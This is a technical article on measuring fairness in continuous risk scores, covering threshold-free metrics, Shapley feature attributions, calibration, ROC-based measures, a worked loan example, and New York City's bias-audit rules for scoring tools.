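# Fairness metrics for continuous scores and feature-level explanations: which families support them and why most do not

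## Scores, decisions and the comparison of seven metric families

Fairness metrics are statistics that compare how a model treats different groups, such as men and women applying for a loan. Researchers have proposed dozens of them. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) traces much of this work to a few public controversies, including a report by the news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among offenders who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled African Americans high risk twice as often as white people. Several later papers disputed that this amounted to bias.

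Most fairness metrics compare yes-or-no results, such as the "high risk" label in the COMPAS dispute, but the underlying model usually produces a number. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and draw on more than 100 factors (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*). An auditor who finds that such scores differ between groups will usually want to know which inputs produce the difference. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022), a paper about a system for monitoring models in use, sorts fairness metrics into seven families and finds that only one both works on continuous output and supports explanations at the level of single features.

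A *score* is the continuous number that a model outputs for a person. The *decision* is 1 (favourable) if the score exceeds a cut-off, called the *threshold*, and 0 otherwise. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses FICO credit scores as its case, where a higher score indicates a greater likelihood of repayment. Thresholds are common because the decision rule with the lowest expected loss is generally a threshold on a risk score, according to *Classification*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. The threshold depends on the losses assigned to the two possible mistakes. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best rule approves everyone whose probability of a good outcome exceeds one half. If wrong approvals are worse than wrong refusals, the threshold is higher.

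A *group* consists of people who share a value of a protected attribute such as sex or race. A model's scores can differ by group even when the attribute is not an input, because many features that each correlate slightly with the attribute can together predict it well. The *outcome label* records what happened to a person, with 1 for the good outcome (the borrower repaid) and 0 for the bad one. This coding is a convention, and Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that the "positive" outcome in the literature is sometimes a new crime. Labels also arrive late. A lender learns whether a borrower repaid only after the loan has run for some time, and never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

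A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups, whether or not it is unjust. The international standards that Barr and colleagues review similarly define bias as a systematic difference in treatment, and define fairness separately, by reference to norms and to the absence of favouritism or unjust discrimination. Unwanted bias does not always lead to an unfair outcome, and an unfair outcome can have other causes.

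### Models that never have one threshold

A threshold suits a lender who either grants a loan or refuses it, but many lenders use risk-based pricing, which the FTC, the US Federal Trade Commission, describes as offering borrowers different interest rates and terms according to their creditworthiness. The FTC gives the example of a company with four rates, 8, 10, 12 and 14 per cent, that uses credit information to pick each customer's rate. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, has a similar example of a credit card issuer whose rates depend in whole or in part on a credit score. Everyone in these examples gets credit, so a single approval threshold would miss the differences in price.

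Kallus and Zhou (2019) describe further uses of risk scores in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. Clinics use them for triage, cities use them to decide which properties to inspect first, and some criminal justice programmes use them to match the intensity of social services to a person's estimated risk. In other models the number itself is the end product, as in the FairCanary case study, where the model predicts a job seeker's starting salary in dollars.

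Scores are also used outside the firm that computes them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments and passes the value to third parties. The court held that producing the value already counts as an automated decision under EU data protection law if the recipient draws strongly on it. Such an agency has many customers, and each can set its own threshold or none, so an auditor of the agency has no single set of decisions to examine. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues on more general grounds for judging the fairness of scores independently of their downstream use.

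An auditor can impose a threshold on such a model, but the finding then depends on the threshold chosen. Ghosh and colleagues draw two hypothetical score distributions for which both groups have a positive prediction rate of about 0.95 with the threshold at 10. With the threshold at 8, the rates are 0.6 and 0.9. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports a similar instability for errors. As the threshold rises, the gap between groups in false positive rates (the share of people with label 0 who receive the positive decision) shrinks towards zero, while the gap in false negative rates (the share of people with label 1 who receive the negative decision) grows towards one. The first change is partly mechanical, since hardly anyone in either group clears a very high threshold by mistake, but the second is not. An auditor who looked at only one of the two rates could therefore find the model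 fair or unfair by moving the threshold.

This is a reason to measure scores directly while still measuring decisions. Where a real threshold exists, it determines who gets the loan, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend using threshold metrics alongside their own.

### Eight loan applicants

A small example makes the metrics easier to compare. A lender scores applicants from two features, x1 and x2, with the formula

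score = 20 + 10·x1 + 5·x2.

Group membership does not enter the formula. Four applicants belong to group A and four to group B.

| Applicant | x1 | x2 | Score | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| A2 | 3 | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| A3 | 5 | 2 | 80 | 1 |
| A4 | 6 | 2 | 90 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| B3 | 4 | 3 | 75 | 0 |
| B4 | 5 | 3 | 85 | 1 |

The score predicts repayment imperfectly. B3 scored 75 but defaulted, and B2 scored 50 but repaid. Everyone in group A has the same value of x2, while both features vary in group B. Eight people are too few for a real audit because chance alone could produce large gaps, but the small sample lets readers check every calculation by hand.

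### Dividing a score among its features

A *feature attribution* divides a model's output, or a disparity, into one amount per input feature. For a single person's score, the usual method with tabular data is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To pay each employee fairly, one looks at how much profit rises when that employee joins a given set of colleagues, and averages the rise over all the sets the employee could join. In a model, the features take the place of the employees. If F is the set of all d features and v(S) is the score one would expect knowing only the features in the subset S, the Shapley value of feature i is

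$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i, which is the change in the expected score when i joins the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders of the d features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The sum is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so software for large models approximates the sum.

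A model cannot run with a feature missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling in the features outside S. The software commonly keeps the person's own values for the features in S, takes the remaining values from someone in the background data, runs the model on the combination, and averages the output over everyone in the background data.

Applicant B1 has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a score of 30, and the background is all eight applicants. When neither feature is known, the expected score is the average of the eight applicants' scores, 63.75. When only x1 is known, it is 40, the average score when x1 = 1 is paired with each of the eight applicants' x2 values. When only x2 is known, it is 53.75, calculated the same way. When both are known, it is B1's own score, 30. Adding x1 first changes the expected score by −23.75, from 63.75 to 40, and then adding x2 changes it by −10, from 40 to 30. Each feature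 contributes the same amount in the reverse order, so the Shapley values are −23.75 for x1 and −10 for x2.

The order made no difference because the formula is linear. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, gives a shortcut for linear models whose features are independent. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the person's value minus the average value. For x1 that is 10 × (1 − 3.375) = −23.75. The paper gives the model's constant, here 20, as the starting point, but the amounts add up only if the starting point is the average score, 63.75. In a model with interactions between features, the contributions depend on the order, so the averaging in the Shapley formula affects the result.

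The two amounts for B1 sum to −33.75, the difference between B1's score of 30 and the average score of 63.75. Attributions that add up to the quantity explained minus its baseline have a property called *efficiency*, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine it with two other conditions. A missing feature must receive nothing, and a feature's amount must never fall when the model changes to rely on that feature at least as much as before. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the property completeness and observe that it matters most when people use a score as a number, for instance to set an insurance premium. A customer who pays 300 euros above the average premium can then see how much of the 300 each feature accounts for.

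Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed *integrated gradients*, which follows a straight line from a baseline input to the person's input. For each feature, the method averages how steeply the score changes with that feature along the line, then multiplies the average by the feature's total change. The resulting amounts again add up to the difference between the two inputs' scores, but the method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees.

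Attributions that satisfy efficiency can still depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that includes gender as an input and uses a baseline of zero for every feature. If the data code men as 0, gender receives an attribution of 0 for a male applicant; if the data code men as 1, it receives −10, although the two models give identical predictions. Averaging over background data avoids this problem but leaves open which background to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution.

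The splicing rule is also open to dispute. Combining B1's x1 = 1 with B3's x2 = 3 makes the model score a combination that none of the eight applicants has. An alternative rule, which yields what Chen and colleagues call conditional Shapley values, fills in the absent features only with values that are plausible given the known ones. It avoids strange combinations but spreads credit among correlated features, even when the model ignores some of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two rules agree only when the features are mutually independent, and cites researchers on both sides. For an auditor who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, splicing from the whole background seems the better default, because a feature that the model ignores always receives zero. An auditor who wants to know what a feature reveals about people, through its links with other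 features, has more reason to prefer the conditional rule.

### The seven families

Ghosh and colleagues took their metric families from an earlier survey of the field. The table below reproduces their marks and adds a definition of each family. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and its *score distribution* is how its members' scores are spread over the possible values.

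| Family | Definition | Continuous output | Feature-level explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Both groups have the same selection rate | No | No |
| Conditional statistical parity | Selection rates are equal among people who match on chosen legitimate factors, such as prior convictions | No | No |
| Equalized odds | Selection rates are equal among people with label 1, and also among people with label 0 | No | No |
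| Equal opportunity | Selection rates are equal among people with label 1 | No | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person would receive the same output if their protected attribute had been different | No | No |
| Statistical independence | The score carries no information about the group; a coefficient measures any departure from this | Yes | No |
| Distributional difference | A distance measures how far apart the groups' score distributions lie | Yes | Yes |

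Ghosh and colleagues call the first five families "conventional" because research and industry use them most. Four of the five compare rates of decisions between groups. The exception is counterfactual fairness, which *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders choose among fairness metrics, defines by comparing a prediction in the actual world with one in a counterfactual world. That comparison does not obviously require a threshold. The field's terminology is also less consistent than the table suggests. Ghosh and colleagues list "disparate treatment" as a related term for all five conventional families, and "individual fairness" as a related term for equal opportunity, which compares groups.

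Metrics that count correct and incorrect decisions need a threshold before they can be applied to scores, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as ad hoc. For explanation, they qualify their "no" by accepting that one can compute Shapley values for metrics that rely on outcome labels, if one assumes that a person's label stays the same when the features change. But they consider the result misleading, because someone with different features is in effect a different case, possibly unlike any in the data. The "yes" for distributional difference is based on an earlier method for explaining one such distance and on their own metric, QDD, which compares mean scores within matching quantile bins.

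The table has no row for *calibration* or *balance*, two well-known kinds of metric that work on scores without a threshold. Calibration requires that, among people with the same score, the same share in each group has label 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it the dominant fairness criterion for risk scores. The two balance conditions require the same average score in both groups, one for people with label 1 and the other for people with label 0. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves that no score can satisfy calibration and both balance conditions except in special cases. The omission of calibration is more surprising because FairCanary discusses it in its text.

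The other omission is ranking metrics. Kallus and Zhou define the xAUC as the probability that a random person with label 1 from one group scores higher than a random person with label 0 from the other. They trained a model on the COMPAS data, with label 1 for people who did not reoffend and label 0 for violent reoffenders. Within each group, the model ranked people about equally well, with probabilities of 0.737 for black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But a black defendant who did not reoffend ranked above a white violent reoffender with probability 0.604, whereas a white defendant who did not reoffend ranked above a black violent reoffender with probability 0.813. Comparing only the within-group figures would have missed this gap. Error rates can reveal a gap of this kind, as ProPublica's figures did for COMPAS, but only at a single threshold, while the xAUC covers the whole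 range of scores. Work on ranking metrics continues, most recently in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026).

### Three senses of "support"

A "yes" or "no" in the table can mean several things, and readers sometimes disagree about the marks because they have different meanings in mind.

A family may support scores or explanations *in its usual definition*. The Wasserstein distance supports scores without adaptation because it takes them as input. It measures the least average amount by which scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Demographic parity, as the table defines it, takes decisions as input, so it can't be applied to scores until a threshold turns them into decisions.

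A metric family may also support scores through a known extension. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds for decisions and extend it to scores in the same paper. A score satisfies equalized odds if it is statistically independent of group among people with the same outcome label. Decisions based on such a score satisfy equalized odds at every threshold. The balance conditions are a weaker extension because they compare only average scores. Garg and colleagues explain that if the score can be only 0 or 1, the average score of people with label 1 is their selection rate, and the balance conditions become equalized odds. Readers who count such extensions will dispute some entries in the first column.

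A stricter standard for explanations requires feature attributions to add up exactly to the disparity. Several methods give every feature a number without meeting this standard. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, shuffles the values of one feature at a time among the people in the data and records how a fairness score such as equal opportunity changes. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* removes one feature at a time, retrains the model without it and recomputes the disparity. Both procedures can help an auditor find a suspicious feature.

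Neither procedure is guaranteed to account for the whole gap. Suppose two features carry the same information and together produce the whole disparity. A model trained without one of them can rely on the other, so removing either one leaves the disparity unchanged, and both receive an importance of zero. An auditor could not use these importances to report how much of the gap comes from each feature, which a lender or regulator is likely to ask.

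## Selection rates and error rates: why they need a threshold and how to remove it

Demographic parity, conditional statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all compare how often two groups receive the favourable decision, but they differ in which members of the groups they compare. In the table below, D is the decision, G the group, Y the outcome label and L a factor that the auditor accepts as legitimate. The last two columns give the rates for the eight loan applicants at thresholds of 55 and 70. For conditional statistical parity, the lender is assumed to treat x1 as legitimate and to separate applicants with x1 of 3 or more from the rest.

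| Criterion | Condition | Rates at 55 (A, B) | Rates at 70 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(D=1\mid G=A)=P(D=1\mid G=B)$ | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Conditional statistical parity | $P(D=1\mid L=l,G=A)=P(D=1\mid L=l,G=B)$ for every l | High x1: 1.00, 1.00. Low x1: 0, 0 | High x1: 0.67, 1.00. Low x1: 0, 0 |
| Equal opportunity | $P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=B)$ | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 |
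| Equalized odds | $P(D=1\mid Y=y,G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y=y,G=B)$ for y = 1 and y = 0 | Label 1: 1.00, 0.50. Label 0: 0, 0.50 | Label 1: 0.67, 0.50. Label 0: 0, 0.50 |

The same decisions can satisfy one criterion and violate another. At a threshold of 55, the lender approves everyone with a high x1 and nobody else, so conditional statistical parity holds. The overall gap is 0.25 because group A has three such applicants and group B has two. At 70, the overall gap disappears, but only because A2 is now rejected while B3, who also has a high x1, is still approved.

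Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction when the groups repay at different rates. A lender who approved exactly the applicants who went on to repay would approve 0.75 of group A and 0.50 of group B. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit perfect prediction, but an auditor can check these two criteria only once the outcome labels are known.

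All four conditions contain the event D = 1, so they cannot be applied directly to scores. The natural substitute is the event that the score exceeds some value t, which someone has to choose. An auditor cannot use an exact score such as 72.4 instead, because hardly anyone receives it.

### How the gaps move with the threshold

The next table covers every threshold that separates the eight applicants. Each row covers thresholds from its first value to just under its second. Each gap is group A's rate minus group B's.

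| Threshold | Selection rate A | Selection rate B | Gap, all applicants | Gap, label 1 | Gap, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 to 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 50 to 60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 60 to 75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 75 to 80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 80 to 85 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
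| 85 to 90 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |

The selection-rate gap switches on and off four times. The gap among people who repaid even changes sign, since at a threshold of 82 group B's repayers do better than group A's. With eight people such jumps are unavoidable, but smooth distributions can behave in the same way, as in the hypothetical example of Ghosh and colleagues. (Both groups' rates in that example fall as the cut-off falls, so the favourable decision goes to people *below* it.)

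One option is to keep the threshold but report each metric as a curve across thresholds. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, a study of face recognition, recomputes every metric at a range of thresholds, along with an index of how much the metrics contradict one another. This shows how the results depend on the threshold, but it gives the auditor a curve, and monitoring systems and regulators usually need a single number.

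### Averaging over every threshold

In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024) turn the curve into a single number. All three work at the credit agency SCHUFA, so the problem is a practical one for them.

Their first step is to rewrite the selection rate. If $F_g(t)$ is the share of group g that scores t or less (the group's cumulative distribution), then the share that scores above t is $1-F_g(t)$. When one group's rate is subtracted from the other's, the ones cancel, and the size of the gap at threshold t is

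$$|F_A(t)-F_B(t)|.$$

This expression depends only on the scores, and t is now a position on the score scale at which to compare two curves. The second step is to average the gap over all positions. Becker and colleagues offer two ways to weight them. If every score value counts equally, the average is

$$\frac{1}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\int_{s_{\min}}^{s_{\max}}|F_A(t)-F_B(t)|\,dt,$$

which is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores divided by the length of the score range. If each value counts in proportion to the number of people who score there, with f the density of scores in the whole population, the average is

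$$\int|F_A(t)-F_B(t)|\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Both averages lie between 0 and 1. The first is the expected gap when the threshold is a score value picked at random. The second is the expected gap when the threshold is the score of a person picked at random. Only the second stays the same when the scores are rescaled, for instance from probabilities to log-odds.

The same steps work within an outcome label. Using only people with label 1 turns equal opportunity into a measure on scores, and repeating the calculation for label 0 gives the other half of equalized odds. For conditional statistical parity, an auditor can compare cumulative distributions among people who match on the legitimate factor, provided every matched set has enough people.

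The averages for the eight applicants follow from the table of gaps. Scores run from 30 to 90, and the selection rates differ by 0.25 over 30 of those 60 points, so the average with all thresholds weighted equally is 0.125. The average weighted by people is the mean of the eight gaps found by placing the threshold at each applicant's score in turn.

| People compared | Every score value counts equally | Every person counts equally |
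|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Label 1 (repaid) | 0.181 | 0.167 |
| Label 0 (defaulted) | 0.375 | 0.250 |

The weighting matters most among defaulters. Their gap of 0.50 covers 45 of the 60 points, but only four of the eight applicants score in that range.

Taking absolute values prevents a gap in favour of one group from cancelling a gap in favour of the other, but it also hides which group each gap favours. Becker and colleagues therefore split each average into the part that favours one group and the part that favours the other. Among repayers, about 8 per cent of the equally weighted average comes from thresholds between 80 and 85, where group B does better, and the rest comes from thresholds where group A does better.

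If the average is zero, the two groups have equal rates at every threshold applied to both. Their rates may still differ if the user of the score sets a different threshold for each group, which is how Hardt and colleagues correct decisions based on unequal scores.

A large average is harder to interpret because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) describe a bank that does not yet know its threshold but knows it will accept only a small probability of default. Gaps among low scores are irrelevant to that bank, so it would do better to put all the weight on the thresholds it might use. A bank that has already chosen one threshold should put all the weight there, which brings back the original criterion. Choosing weights is thus a milder version of choosing a threshold, and the auditor still has to justify the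 choice.

### Comparing average scores

Score versions of these criteria existed well before 2024. The best known are the balance conditions of *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. In the running example, people with label 1 have an average score of 76.7 in group A and 67.5 in group B, while defaulters average 40 and 52.5. The same paper describes equal average scores over *all* members of each group as a version of statistical parity, also called demographic parity. In the example, those averages are 67.5 in group A and 60 in group B.

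Average scores are easy to compute and explain, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Becker and colleagues prove that the difference between two group averages, divided by the score range, never exceeds the equally weighted average gap. For repayers, the difference of 9.2 points is 0.153 of the range, while the average gap is 0.181. The first number is smaller because group B does better at the thresholds between 80 and 85.

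Groups with the same average score can have very different selection rates. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group scores 20 and half scores 80, both averages are 50, but at a threshold of 60 the selection rates are 0 and 0.5. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) trains classifiers with a penalty on differences in average score, because the selection-rate gap itself jumps as the model changes and is hard to optimise. The paper states that equal averages do not imply equal decision rates, and that reducing the penalty need not reduce the gap in decisions.

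### Fair regression

Research on regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a first-year grade average, reached similar definitions by another route. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, observe that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or a no, because such tools limit their autonomy, and prefer scores. Their version of statistical parity requires

$$P(S\ge z\mid G=g)=P(S\ge z)$$

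for every group g and every value z. Any decision rule that applies one threshold to such scores then satisfies demographic parity.

Exact equality at every z is a strict requirement, so Agarwal and colleagues allow each group a tolerance, which its gap from the whole population may not exceed at any z. A group's largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Limiting the largest gap protects people near the worst threshold. Limiting the average gap might not, because the average can be small even when the gap is large over a narrow range of scores. To train a model under this limit on the largest gap, they divide the score range into a fine grid and treat each grid point as a separate yes-or-no problem.

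Their other definition, *bounded group loss*, requires the average prediction error in every group to stay below a fixed level. It needs no threshold because it compares each prediction with the true value. If no model can meet that level for some group, the authors recommend collecting more data on that group or finding more informative features for it.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) uses a finite list of thresholds, rather than one threshold or all of them, and requires the same share of each group to fall below each one. This suits a lender with four interest rates, such as the one in the FTC's example. If the lender assigns rates by score, only three thresholds affect what anyone pays, and a difference between groups at a score between two of those thresholds changes nobody's rate.

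### Calibration

Calibration takes scores directly because it reverses the comparison. Equalized odds fixes the outcome label and compares scores, while calibration fixes the score and compares outcome labels:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=B)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

A stricter version, for scores presented as probabilities, also requires both sides to equal s. Garg and colleagues note that scores that satisfy the weaker version can be transformed to satisfy the stricter one.

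*Inherent Trade-Offs* gives a practical reason to want calibration. If a score of 80 goes with a higher repayment rate in group A than in group B, anyone who sees both the score and the group has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The paper's impossibility theorem, which concerns the stricter version of calibration, holds unless the features predict every outcome perfectly or both groups have the same share of people with label 1.

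Some thresholds remain, because few people share an exact score and an auditor has to sort scores into bins. With two bins divided at 70, half of the low scorers in each group of the running example repaid. Among the high scorers, both members of group A repaid but only one of the two in group B did. High scores therefore overstate group B's repayment relative to group A's, although group B's repayers score lower on average than group A's. An auditor could use the same eight people to argue that the scores favour group B or that they disfavour it.

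Becker and colleagues average calibration gaps over scores in the same way as rate gaps, but they doubt that calibration alone protects anyone. A lender could mix the safe and risky members of one group, give them all the same intermediate score, and remain calibrated. Ordinary training also tends to produce calibration, particularly if the features reveal group membership, so calibration is weak evidence that anyone has attended to fairness.

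### Measures based on ROC curves

The *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate (the share of people with label 1 who clear the threshold) against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the score range to the bottom. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a random person with label 1 outscores a random person with label 0. Both summarise how well a score ranks people without depending on a particular threshold.

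ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, is the area between the groups' ROC curves. In the running example, every repayer in group A outscores the group's only defaulter, so A's AUC is 1. Group B's AUC is 0.75, because B2 repaid with a score of 50 while B3 defaulted with 75. The curves do not cross, so ABROCA equals the difference between the two AUCs, 0.25.

ABROCA does not detect a constant shift in one group's scores. Suppose a model subtracts 20 points from everybody in group B. The ranking within group B is unchanged, so its ROC curve and ABROCA are also unchanged. At any shared threshold, however, group B may now receive far fewer loans. The two curves show the same pairs of error rates, but each group reaches a given pair at a different threshold.

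The cross-group ROC curve of Kallus and Zhou fixes this by plotting the true positive rate of one group against the false positive rate of the other. The area under it is the xAUC, and Becker and colleagues measure the area between the two cross-group curves. To help locate a disparity, Kallus and Zhou also compare each group's members with people of the opposite label from both groups. In their COMPAS model, black defendants who did not reoffend were ranked as less risky than a random violent reoffender with probability 0.698, against 0.781 for white defendants. A random non-reoffender was ranked as less risky than a black violent reoffender with probability 0.766, and less risky than a white one with probability 0.641. Because the gap is wider in the second comparison, Kallus and Zhou conclude that the disparity comes mainly from risky white defendants getting the benefit of the doubt.

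Two groups can have equal areas under their curves and still differ at particular thresholds. Vogel and colleagues construct credit scores in which defaulters from both groups have the same distribution. Creditworthy people in one group have scores spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1, while those in the other mostly score above 0.8, with a few much lower. The areas are equal, but the groups' true positive rates differ widely at the strict thresholds the bank in the example would use. To address this, Vogel and colleagues require equality at chosen points on the curves.

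ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, cannot be negative, so random differences between the groups push it upwards. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated groups with identical true ROC curves and found that ABROCA values were skewed and inflated, depending on sample size and on how unevenly the outcome labels were split. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) found that ABROCA follows no standard distribution and proposed a test that randomly reassigns people to groups and checks how often the resulting ABROCA is at least as large as the real one. The same caution applies to averages of absolute rate gaps. Becker and colleagues ran a similar test for each of their results, with 1,000 reshufflings.

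### What the measures find on real and synthetic data

Becker and colleagues applied the measures to COMPAS scores, comparing African-American with white defendants. They reversed the scores so that a high value is favourable. Where a weighting applies, the figures below weight each threshold by the number of people with that score.

| Measure | Value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap (label 1) | 0.161 | below 0.01 |
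| False positive rate gap (label 0) | 0.154 | below 0.01 |
| Calibration gap | 0.034 | 0.30 |
| Area between within-group ROC curves (ABROCA) | 0.016 | 0.31 |
| Area between cross-group ROC curves | 0.273 | below 0.01 |

Both rate gaps disadvantaged African-American defendants at every threshold. Equal weighting gives almost the same gaps, 0.152 and 0.163. An auditor who relied on ABROCA or on calibration would have found no disparity distinguishable from chance. The original dispute over COMPAS was similar: ProPublica pointed to error rates, while the developer defended the scores with calibration and equal within-group AUCs. Averaging over thresholds does not settle which of them chose the right criterion, but it shows that ProPublica's finding did not result from a convenient choice of threshold.

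The weighting made more difference on the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of 32,561 people. Becker and colleagues trained three models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared women with men.

| Measure | Logistic regression with sex | Logistic regression without sex | XGBoost with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap, weighted by people | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
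| True positive rate gap, equal weights | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| False positive rate gap, weighted by people | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| False positive rate gap, equal weights | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| ABROCA | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

For the first model, the false positive gap is larger than the true positive gap when each score value is weighted by the number of people who have it, but smaller when all score values count equally. Most people in the data have low incomes and low scores, so weighting by people emphasises thresholds near the bottom of the scale. An auditor deciding which kind of error to address first would reach opposite conclusions under the two weightings.

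ABROCA showed the disparity in the wrong direction. About 98 per cent of the area between the curves favoured women, because the models ranked women against other women more accurately than men against other men. Yet the logistic models gave women lower true and false positive rates at every shared threshold. Removing sex from the inputs reduced the rate gaps by roughly a sixth to a third, while ABROCA barely changed.

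A smaller experiment with 1,000 German borrowers shows why the direction of a gap matters as much as its size. With sex among the inputs, the true positive gap was 0.083 and almost entirely against women. Without sex, the gap fell to 0.048 and mostly favoured women. The reversal may be noise, since reshuffling gave the second gap a p-value of 0.32. The calibration gaps in this dataset were close to 0.3 but still not significant, which suggests the sample was too small for the 50 bins used.

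The synthetic test shows a weakness that the cross-group ROC measure shares with ABROCA. Becker and colleagues drew scores for people with label 0 from two fixed distributions, centred at −1 for one group and −1.3 for the other. They centred the scores of people with label 1 at r and 1.2r, then increased r, which moved the two groups' label-1 scores steadily apart. The true positive gap reflected this change, but neither ROC measure did, because once nearly everyone with label 1 outranks nearly everyone with label 0, all the ROC curves are close to perfect and there is almost no area between them.

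Whether this failure matters depends on how the scores are used. A lender whose threshold falls between the two clusters makes hardly any mistakes in either group, so the ROC measures correctly show no disparity. A lender that sets interest rates by score charges repayers in the two groups different rates, and the ROC measures do not detect this. The test therefore supports the rate-based averages most strongly when no single threshold exists. Becker and colleagues also prove that if the true and false positive gaps are both zero at every threshold, both ROC measures are zero, but that the converse can fail.

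Such measures are still little used. Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 papers from January 2023 to March 2024 that measured a model's fairness. Of these, 11 used equal opportunity, 10 used statistical parity and 8 used equalized odds. Comparisons of AUC and calibration, the only measures on their list for continuous output, appeared in two papers each, and balance appeared in none. Auditors can use fair-scoring, an open-source package that implements the measures of Becker and colleagues and the ROC-based measures of Vogel and colleagues. It takes a continuous score, a binary outcome label and a group for each person. According to its documentation, other packages typically deal with decisions.

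### The four-fifths rule and New York's Local Law 144

The best-known legal test for selection rates is the *four-fifths rule* in US guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The running example fails at a threshold of 55, where the ratio is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67, but passes at 70, where the ratio is 1.

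The ratio of two groups' selection rates depends on which side of the threshold receives the favourable decision, but the size of the difference does not. In the example of Ghosh and colleagues, people below the threshold receive it, and the rates of 0.6 and 0.9 differ by 0.3 and have a ratio of 0.67. If people above the threshold received it instead, the rates would be 0.4 and 0.1, which still differ by 0.3 but have a ratio of 0.25. Ratios also become unstable at very high thresholds, where a handful of people can double a group's selection rate.

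New York City had to define such a ratio for scores under its Local Law 144. The law prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The legal definition of a tool, quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive, includes software that issues "a score, classification or recommendation". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets the detailed requirements. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page lists its rule as adopted and in effect from 5 July 2023.

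The auditor computes selection rates for tools that select candidates. For tools that score candidates, the auditor finds the median score of the full sample and then computes each category's *scoring rate*, the rate at which its members score above that median (quoted in Mufson, Moss and Lamm, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, 2023). A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the published summary to include the scoring rates and the number of applicants in each category.

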